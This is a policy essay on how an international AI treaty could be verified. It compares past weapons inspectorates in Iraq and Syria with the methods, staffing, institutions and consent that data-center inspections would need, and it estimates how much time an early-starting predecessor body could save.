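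Ekéus expected the job to take about six months, but UNSCOM stayed for more than seven years and still could not confirm that Iraq had disarmed completely, partly because Iraq had destroyed so much without witnesses. *Disarming Iraq* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2004) notes that these unresolved questions became central to the American and British case for invading in 2003. The invaders found no large stockpiles. UNSCOM had removed much of the danger but could not prove this to governments that expected Iraq to cheat.

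More experience would not necessarily have prevented the early mistakes. The IAEA had inspected Iraq before the war and given it high marks, because its inspectors visited only declared sites while Iraq ran a large nuclear weapons program elsewhere. After the war the Council let UNSCOM's chairman choose the undeclared sites that IAEA teams would search, and in September 1991 one team found extensive documents on the program. Iraqi officials kept the team in a parking lot for four days to stop it from leaving with the documents.

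Ekéus told Krasno that the IAEA treated Iraq as innocent until proven guilty, while UNSCOM did the opposite. He was not a neutral judge, but the nuclear case suggests that an old institution can have the wrong habits for a new job. The Council seems to have had a similar worry. It gave the task to the IAEA's director general personally, and Ekéus believed this was meant to keep the agency's governing board from negotiating over it.

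### Four days to Damascus

On 21 August 2013 a chemical attack killed many civilians in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes against the Syrian government. On 14 September Washington and Moscow agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria applied to join the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day.

The convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), set the deadlines for destroying the weapons on 27 September. Hours later the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118, which required Syria to comply and threatened further measures if it didn't, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission. On 1 October, 19 people from the OPCW and 16 from the UN arrived in Damascus. Inspectors made their first verification visit on 6 October, and Syrian workers began cutting up warheads and bombs under their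 supervision (United Nations, *Letter dated 7 October 2013 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President*, 2013).

Inspectors had already visited 11 sites by 17 October, the day after the joint mission was formally established. According to a report quoted in The Trench's *Syria's CW declaration*, Syria was expected to finish disabling its declared production equipment by 1 November, five weeks after the resolution, except perhaps at two sites that were too dangerous to reach.

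The new mission in Syria relied almost entirely on existing people and agreements. The OPCW had been training chemical inspectors since the 1990s. The UN team consisted mostly of logistics and security staff, with a doctor and interpreters. The two organizations had signed a cooperation agreement in 2001 and another on security in 2011, so they didn't have to negotiate those terms during the mission, when shells were landing near their hotel. UN investigators had also just been in Syria to examine the Ghouta attack.

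The mission ended in September 2014, after overseeing the removal or destruction of the weapons Syria had declared. But the declaration was incomplete. The OPCW later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in March 2017, a finding that led to Syria's partial suspension in 2021. As in Iraq, the inspectors had much more trouble with what the government hid than with what it declared, which they dealt with quickly.

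### New institutions with experienced people

Both governments were under heavy pressure to admit inspectors. Iraq had lost a war and could not sell its oil. Syria was threatened with air strikes, and Russia, its main ally, had helped write the plan. The pressure came from a Security Council whose permanent members agreed, at least at first. When they later disagreed about Iraq, its government took advantage of the split. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* calls unity among those members a prerequisite for effective UN inspections.

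Pressure got the inspectors in, but their competence came from the Geneva talks, defense laboratories, the IAEA and the OPCW. UNSCOM, hastily assembled for Iraq, also helped train the inspectorate that went to Syria in 2013. In 1993 UNSCOM reported that John Gee, one of its members, had left to become director of verification at the organization preparing for the OPCW, and Ron Manley was leaving to run that organization's chemical weapons branch.

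One argument for waiting is that nobody had to found UNSCOM in advance. Its chemists already had other jobs, and governments released them when the Security Council asked. UNSCOM also found that it could write only general plans before it knew the situation in Iraq. Its first teams worked out detailed procedures on site, which later teams used as templates. An AI inspectorate created in 2026 might likewise write detailed procedures that its inspectors would discard soon after starting work in a real data center.

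But the Geneva talks were preparation for a treaty that did not yet exist. Without them, Ekéus would have had no established group of people to recruit from, and the chemical inspections might have gone more like the biological ones. So Iraq is good evidence that governments can found the organization late, but much weaker evidence that they can start learning the subject late. Syria is weaker evidence for waiting than it seems, because the most important institution had already been working for 16 years.

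UNMOVIC argued for preparing in advance. It said that an inspectorate needs technical equipment and detailed knowledge from earlier inspections, and that neither can be "acquired instantly". UNSCOM's slow progress against Iraqi concealment supports this view, although inspectors might be expected to value their own experience.

### The trouble with borrowed inspectors

UNSCOM could start quickly because governments lent it staff, but those governments still employed them. UNMOVIC's history says it was sometimes hard to show that these staff answered only to UNSCOM.

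The problem was worst with intelligence. To find hidden sites, UNSCOM needed information from governments that spied on Iraq. Ekéus wrote to many of them soon after his appointment, but at first only the United States answered. American surveillance planes and photographs then helped inspectors decide where to go. Iraqi officials could reasonably wonder whether UNSCOM was also giving information to the United States, especially since the United States might bomb the places inspectors had visited.

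In October 1997 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM's American staff leave and that the U-2 flights stop. It expelled the Americans in November, and UNSCOM temporarily withdrew most of its other staff. Cooperation collapsed the following year, and the inspectors left for good in December 1998. The next month American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Iraq had been obstructing inspectors since 1991, when it had a lot to hide, so the spying can't explain the whole breakdown. But the spying gave Iraq a believable excuse and made UNSCOM very hard to defend.

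The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in 1999. Unlike UNSCOM, UNMOVIC employed nearly all its inspectors itself, and it bought most of its own equipment. It accepted intelligence from governments but was not supposed to give any back, and only its chairman and one other official received it, according to the Washington Institute. UNSCOM had sometimes relied on a single national laboratory to test samples and had not given Iraq a portion, so Iraq disputed several results. UNMOVIC's rules required at least two laboratories to test each sample, with one portion for Iraq and another kept in reserve.

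UNMOVIC had time for these reforms because Iraq did not admit its inspectors until November 2002. It used the wait to give recruits several weeks of training and to build a list of inspectors from more than 50 countries whom it could call at short notice. By 2006 more than 300 people outside its own staff had confirmed they were available. An AI inspectorate could build a similar list fairly cheaply. UNMOVIC still ran short of experienced people once inspections began, because it needed the same experts to lead teams in Iraq and write reports in New York.

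Independence also had a drawback. UNMOVIC concedes that many governments had given UNSCOM their best people in the early years, and it put more weight than UNSCOM did on recruiting from many countries. It still thought hiring its own staff was the better choice.

### An agreement between equals

Nobody can force the United States or China to accept AI inspectors, because each has a veto in the Security Council and neither has just lost a war. UNMOVIC warns that many of its lessons may not apply elsewhere, and that the right to go anywhere at any time is unlikely to be a model for later inspections. Even Iraq, after its defeat, took almost six weeks to agree on the inspectors' rights. American and Chinese lawyers would bargain over each of those rights, starting with whether an inspector could copy a file and take it out of the building.

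Consent could make inspections easier in some ways. UNMOVIC contrasts Iraq with South Africa and Libya, which admitted to past weapons programs and invited inspectors to check that the programs had ended. Those inspections went smoothly. If the United States and China both wanted a treaty, they might obstruct each other's inspectors less than Iraq did. But South Africa and Libya were giving up their programs, while the United States and China would probably keep developing AI up to the agreed limit, so they would still have valuable secrets to protect and possibly a reason to cheat.

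It is less clear whether an AI inspectorate would lack experts. Hardly anyone has inspected a data center to verify a treaty, but most of UNSCOM's recruits had little training as international inspectors either. They knew about weapons and learned inspection on the job. Governments could probably recruit engineers who run large clusters and train models, and have them learn inspection on the job too.

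An AI verification body set up in a hurry could start counting chips within weeks, much as UNSCOM started by counting shells and missiles, but it would still have no way to find out what the chips had computed. It would have no equivalent of the Finnish and Swedish laboratories, which in 1991 could already identify sarin in a sample regardless of who supplied it. In this respect AI looks more like Iraq's biological program than its chemical one, because inspectors would be looking for forbidden work on equipment that also has ordinary uses.

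Borrowed experts would also cause more suspicion than they did in Iraq. Most of the people who know the largest clusters best work for American and Chinese companies. An American engineer inspecting a Chinese data center could learn things useful to an employer back home, even if the CIA were not involved. Recruiting from 50 countries would make the inspectorate look more neutral, but many of those inspectors would never have worked on one of the largest clusters.

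If the two powers sent their own inspectors instead, each could assume that the other's were spies. This would be more honest than UNSCOM's arrangement, but it would encourage the host to show inspectors as little as possible. Rules like UNMOVIC's for sampling might help a little. The host could keep a copy of every record inspectors took, and two teams could analyze it separately. That would make it harder for either side to invent a violation, but inspectors could still learn secrets from the record.

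A mock inspection of the kind Milton wants could show how far expertise in running AI systems can replace inspection experience. A dozen cluster engineers would get three days of training, as UNSCOM's chief inspectors did, and then look for hidden chips and a disguised training run. If they found the chips but not the run, borrowing experts at the last minute would be enough to start inspections but not to verify the treaty.

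## What would take the time, and what a predecessor could shorten

A verification body needs methods, people, an institution and consent. Past inspectorates differed in which of these they lacked, but founding the organization was never the slowest step in the cases here. For chemical weapons in Iraq, governments already had the methods and people, and Iraq had consented because it was defeated. Only the institution was missing, and UNSCOM was at work within weeks. For biological weapons, governments had few experts and no tested methods, and UNSCOM needed four years to get Iraq to admit to an offensive program. In Syria, inspectors were waiting only for consent. The test-ban seismologists had a basic design by 1978, but governments did not start negotiating until 1994.

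An AI treaty signed tomorrow would be short of all four.

### What engineers would have to build

Harack and colleagues estimated in July 2025 that a "crash program" could make a few key data centers verifiable in about a year, and that a sturdier system covering more of the world's compute would take one to three years of intense effort. They think most of the technology already exists, and that the time would be spent adapting it, installing it and getting rival governments to cooperate.

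Their design relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string of characters calculated from a file. It reveals nothing about the file, but anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the string and confirm that it is the same one. The system would work in four steps:

1. While the chips run, hardware in the inspected state's data center produces commitments for the code and data they use. The verifying party keeps these.
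2. Later, the inspected state takes the code and data to a neutral data center that both sides have built and both guard.
3. Computers there recalculate the commitments, to confirm that nobody has swapped the files, and test the files against the treaty's rules.
4. Only the verdict leaves the building.

Engineers could produce the commitments in two ways. Some recent AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, have a security feature called confidential computing, which can prove what code a chip ran without revealing the data. Using it would save time, but both sides would have to trust chips that neither can fully inspect. Engineers could instead put new devices in the network equipment that connects the chips. These devices can be fairly simple, so both sides could watch an older factory make them. Harack and colleagues think the devices might take only several months of focused work, compared with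 several years for new features inside AI chips.

The neutral data center is most likely to cause delays. Construction could start at once, but nobody has publicly shown how to secure such a building against the best state hackers, and letting two rivals monitor it makes this harder. Money is probably a smaller obstacle. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cites a RAND estimate of $37 million to $50 million for a small, highly secure data center, although that center would serve only one country.

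All these estimates count from the start of a serious effort, which had not begun by 2026. The Institute for Progress wrote that year that most of the promising ideas were not yet working prototypes.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, sorts the possible methods into six layers. Each layer, if fully developed, could provide evidence of compliance on its own, so a cheating state would have to defeat several at once. The layers are meant for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and could miss smaller ones. The table gives each layer's readiness in July 2025.

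| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Some versions are on sale, but they have severe security problems, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Not ready, though some versions would fit existing chips |
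| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, and trusted computers rerun samples of the declared work to see whether the totals add up | Not ready, with unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Ready, but useless if everyone involved is loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Nearly ready, but people can lie |
| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted messages reveal violations | In use, but others can't easily check the findings |

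The layers that governments could use soonest all depend on people. Harack and colleagues point out that a government planning to cheat would give the work to staff it trusted and keep them away from interviewers. A whistleblower program would probably work better at a company in San Francisco than at a military laboratory in either country.

Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the three technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. For example, they need software that can determine from the traffic between chips whether a cluster ran only the job its owner declared. They also need to predict how much power a declared job should use, so that unexplained extra use stands out.

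*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a pilot that tested one piece of this. The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed that organizations can inspect code together and then run it on each other's private data without seeing the data. Harack thinks AI companies and oversight bodies could already use this approach at scale for commercial models. But it relies on confidential computing, which chip makers didn't design to keep out the United States or China, so Harack would not trust it with state secrets. The three participants also wanted the pilot to work, a weakness it shares with the safety institutes' other tests.

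Data center equipment would be less useful if the treaty restricted research as well as computation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions, including whistleblowers, automated code reviews and sting operations. Some of these need investigators more than chip engineers.

David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who disclaims expertise, argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that if governments agreed to pause training before the verification equipment was ready, they would probably have to shut data centers down and rely on inspectors and satellites. The post usefully adds that the equipment would let the data centers reopen. Early work on methods might therefore make a treaty cheaper to keep without making it start any sooner.

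An improvised pause might also become less stable over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which countries' chip stocks keep growing during a pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier and the less time others have to respond. In one example, cooperation can last until about month 19. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but engineers who started work on verification only when the pause began could easily need longer.

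### Where the skills are now

Only about 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, a count the Institute for Progress calls optimistic. A crash program would need many more, and most of the people who could join it currently work on other things.

Hardware and security engineers may be the hardest to recruit. They would have to design network taps that don't slow a data center down, put them in cases that show tampering, and search the other side's devices for hidden functions. The people who can do this mostly work for chip makers, cloud companies and intelligence agencies. None of the four candidates employs many of them, though the safety institutes do have engineers who could help recognize a disguised training run.

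Those engineers could learn more by working inside an AI company. The Institute for Progress wants the American safety institute to place staff in the leading companies so that the government knows more about their major research projects, internal use of new models and risk management.

Embedded staff could see how a company plans its training runs, which records it keeps and what an ordinary week looks like. But their job would be to follow the company's research and safety work, so they would get no practice looking for missing chips. The US government might also hesitate to let someone who had spent a year inside Anthropic join an inspectorate with Chinese colleagues. That person might be more useful training American inspectors or escorting Chinese inspectors around American sites.

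Ordinary inspectors should be easier to find. UNSCOM and its successor trained recruits for site visits in days or weeks. Harack and colleagues think that someone walking through a data center would see little beyond the layout, equipment and cabling, which an inspector comes to check. Inspectors could not keep rechecking all of the world's millions of AI chips, so they would check each site once, then return after repairs, when something looked suspicious, or at random.

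Reading code is more sensitive, because people remember what they read. Harack and colleagues suggest banning those who do it from working for governments or leading AI companies for some years. In extreme cases they might have to live at an isolated site for years, which Harack and colleagues admit would seldom be workable. Such a post would be hard to fill on an international inspector's pay.

A contest proposed by the Institute for Progress would train people and test methods at the same time. Each team, perhaps from a safety institute or an AI company, would get a small cluster of chips and sign mock agreements about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that someone else had broken one. The hardware is the main expense. A single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes might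 cost tens of millions, which a government could afford but most university laboratories could not.

### A national laboratory instead of an international host

Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an international institution should verify an AI treaty. They think such an institution is most valuable when three or more states have to follow complicated procedures together.

The United States and China could perhaps do without an international body, but developers from both countries also use chips elsewhere. According to the Institute for Progress, the White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a cloud service to train its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Inspectors would need Thailand's permission to check a training run like that, and Thai officials might find it easier to admit an international body than the United States or China.

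Developing the methods doesn't require an international institution. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a verification project at a US Department of Energy national laboratory. The proposal is part of a plan for the American government to take over the development of AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks, but a laboratory could carry out the project without the takeover.

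Hastings-Woodhouse suggests Sandia National Laboratories, which already does research on remote sensing and verification. Its staff could study whether electricity use reveals an unauthorized training run, and how to find undeclared data centers from a distance. The government would also hire Nvidia to help design hardware, and could legally require the company to give the contract priority. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate that prototypes of one type of device, which would block forbidden computations, might take about 18 months of concerted work.

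The American government could start this project without a treaty, a foreign partner or a vote in any international body. It has done something similar before. The Institute for Progress mentions Project Vela, in which the Pentagon's research agency worked on ways to verify Soviet compliance with the 1963 test ban.

Getting China to accept the results would be difficult. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that verification staff would need less strict security clearances than people building the most powerful AI, so they could work with foreigners more easily. But Sandia also works on nuclear weapons, so Chinese engineers seem unlikely to work there. China could set up a similar project in one of its own laboratories, and the two projects could exchange devices for the other side to attack.

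### Whether joint work builds consent

Governments have to consent several times: to a limit, to a list of what inspectors may do, and to each visit. Some of these decisions are much quicker than others. On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, leaving chip export controls out of the proposal. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Beijing had not said whether it would accept. Eight days later, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the two countries had agreed on a channel. But a channel for warnings doesn't give inspectors access to buildings. The START I verification protocol, which did give them access, ran to 500 pages.

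The Center for Humane Technology argues in its podcast that technology has to come first, because rivals can't trust each other until they have the tools to check. The Cold War only partly supports this. The joint measurements of nuclear tests in 1988 settled the dispute over Soviet cheating and made further agreement easier, but they couldn't begin until Gorbachev made the political decision to allow them.

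A group of Chinese and Western researchers, without waiting for their governments, published a study on 24 November 2026 of how the United States and China might cooperate on verification (Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*). They think verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks. Their paper commits neither government to anything, but officials who want to start joint trials will know which researchers to contact.

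The Institute for Progress accepts that American government involvement could make other countries trust the technology less. Ideally, it would have them take part in the research or at least observe it, but it thinks starting quickly is probably more important than winning them over. That is sensible if engineering takes longest, but it could be a serious mistake if consent does, since Beijing might reject a finished American device and the engineers would have to begin again with Chinese partners.

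The new US-China dialogue could provide some evidence on whether joint work builds consent to inspections. Officials from both countries could say which inspections they would accept at a particular data center, let their engineers run a joint trial, and then answer again. If their answers hadn't changed, joint work would look like a poor way to build consent.

Governments can also avoid making consent harder to give. Harack and colleagues advise against putting AI data centers next to advanced weapons or the factories that make them. A country that ignores this advice may later have to refuse inspectors or move the chips, and either could delay a treaty more than unfinished equipment would.

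### The same work begun at two different times

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit training runs and want to verify what the chips compute at their 20 largest data centers. The durations below are illustrative guesses, although 24 months for developing the equipment is within the range Harack and colleagues give for a whole system.

| Task | Months needed if work begins at the agreement | Months left at the agreement if work began two years earlier |
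|---|---|---|
| Methods: develop and test the equipment | 24 | 0 |
| People: recruit and train staff | 9 | 0 |
| Institution: agree on a budget, rules and offices | 6 | 0 |
| Consent: settle what inspectors may do at each site | 12 | 12 |
| Installation: fit the equipment and build the neutral data center | 9 | 9 |
| **Total** | **24 + 9 = 33** | **12 + 9 = 21** |

The first four tasks can go on at the same time, but installation has to wait for all of them. So:

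time to verification = longest of the first four tasks + installation

Even with an early start, consent still takes 12 months, because negotiators can't settle inspectors' rights until they know what the treaty will limit. Neither government would build the neutral data center before then either.

A two-year head start therefore saves only one year. Once the equipment is ready, everyone is waiting for the lawyers.

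With these numbers, the time saved depends on what the predecessor works on. If it spent the two years hiring staff and setting up an office but developed no equipment, verification would still take 33 months. If it were only a laboratory developing the equipment, with no inspectors or diplomats, verification would take 21 months. That is the same as if it had prepared everything, because governments could recruit staff and set up the institution while the lawyers were negotiating.

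The early start still saves a year if the treaty differs from what the engineers expected and they have to redo half their work, because the rework would take 12 months, no longer than the negotiations. But if AI cut equipment development from 24 months to six, starting at the agreement would also take 21 months, and the predecessor would save no time.

Now suppose that consent takes 36 months. Verification takes 45 months whether the engineers start early or late, unless their work shortens the negotiations. If joint trials produced equipment that revealed less, and this cut the negotiations to 18 months, the total would fall to 27 months. That would save 18 months, more than in the original example, but it depends on Chinese officials trusting the equipment. An American laboratory working alone might finish the equipment just as early without shortening the total.

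In the meantime, states could count chips, interview staff, and switch off data centers they couldn't check. A shorter wait would mean fewer months of idle chips and intrusive inspections.

### What each candidate could hand over

The table compares the four candidates with a body founded for the treaty.

| | US and Chinese participation | Mandate | Relevant skills | Handling of secrets | What it could hand over |
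|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety institutes' network | US only | Compare ways of testing AI; no inspections | Testing and attacking models | Some members handle companies' secrets; no shared system for inspections | Engineers who could learn to spot disguised training runs |
| IAEA | Both, but as nuclear powers they choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection | Nuclear material and facilities | Inspections, inventories, seals | Long experience with states' confidential reports | Training, procedures, retired inspectors |
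| OECD | US only, though both belong to FATF | Standards, statistics and policy reviews | Definitions, questionnaires, peer review | Mostly publishes what it collects | Treaty definitions, reporting forms, a model for peer review |
| UN scientific panel | Two scientists from each; the US voted against appointing the members | Summarize research on civilian AI | Judging evidence | Publishes its evidence | An account of what inspectors can check that both countries' scientists accept |
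| New body | Whatever the treaty says | Written for the job | None until it hires people | Rules written for AI, but no record of keeping them | Nothing at first; it would receive the others' work |

Scher and colleagues design a new body around a coalition led by the United States and China, which could solve the problem of participation in a way that no existing institution can. But the new body would have no skills at first, and existing institutions could supply some of the skills it needs without becoming inspectorates themselves.

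National laboratories and willing safety institutes could develop the equipment, the slowest task in the original timeline. Retired IAEA inspectors could write inspection procedures, starting with the agency tools that Krawec reviewed. The OECD could draft definitions. The UN panel could assess the test results, building on a short guide from another group of UN advisers, the Scientific Advisory Board. *Verification of Frontier AI* (United Nations, 2025) sets out the case for basing verification on compute.

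The Institute for Progress wants the network of AI safety institutes to work with China on verification techniques, which would bring in the most important country now missing from the network. The American member would first have to stop treating the network as a place to counter authoritarian influence. If it won't, engineers could meet through the US-China dialogue instead.

After signing a treaty, governments could set up a preparatory commission to collect the designs, procedures and definitions and hire the first staff. Nobody would need to amend the IAEA's statute or ask the General Assembly for a new resolution.

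Dividing the work risks leaving nobody to make sure the pieces fit together. Retired inspectors might write a procedure for a device they had never seen, or the OECD might define a training run in a way the device couldn't measure. The Institute for Progress says no organization now has the job of making sure verification technology is ready if states need it soon. It proposes giving that job to a consortium of American companies and the American safety institute, but China would hardly accept that as a neutral coordinator. Both countries might accept a small joint office under the US-China dialogue, and that office could require the contributors to test everything together in a working data center once a year.

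That office would also have to decide who sees the results. If an attacking team found a way to fool a network tap, engineers in both countries would need the details to fix it, but the same details would help anyone planning to cheat. The UN panel could report that the tap had failed without explaining how.
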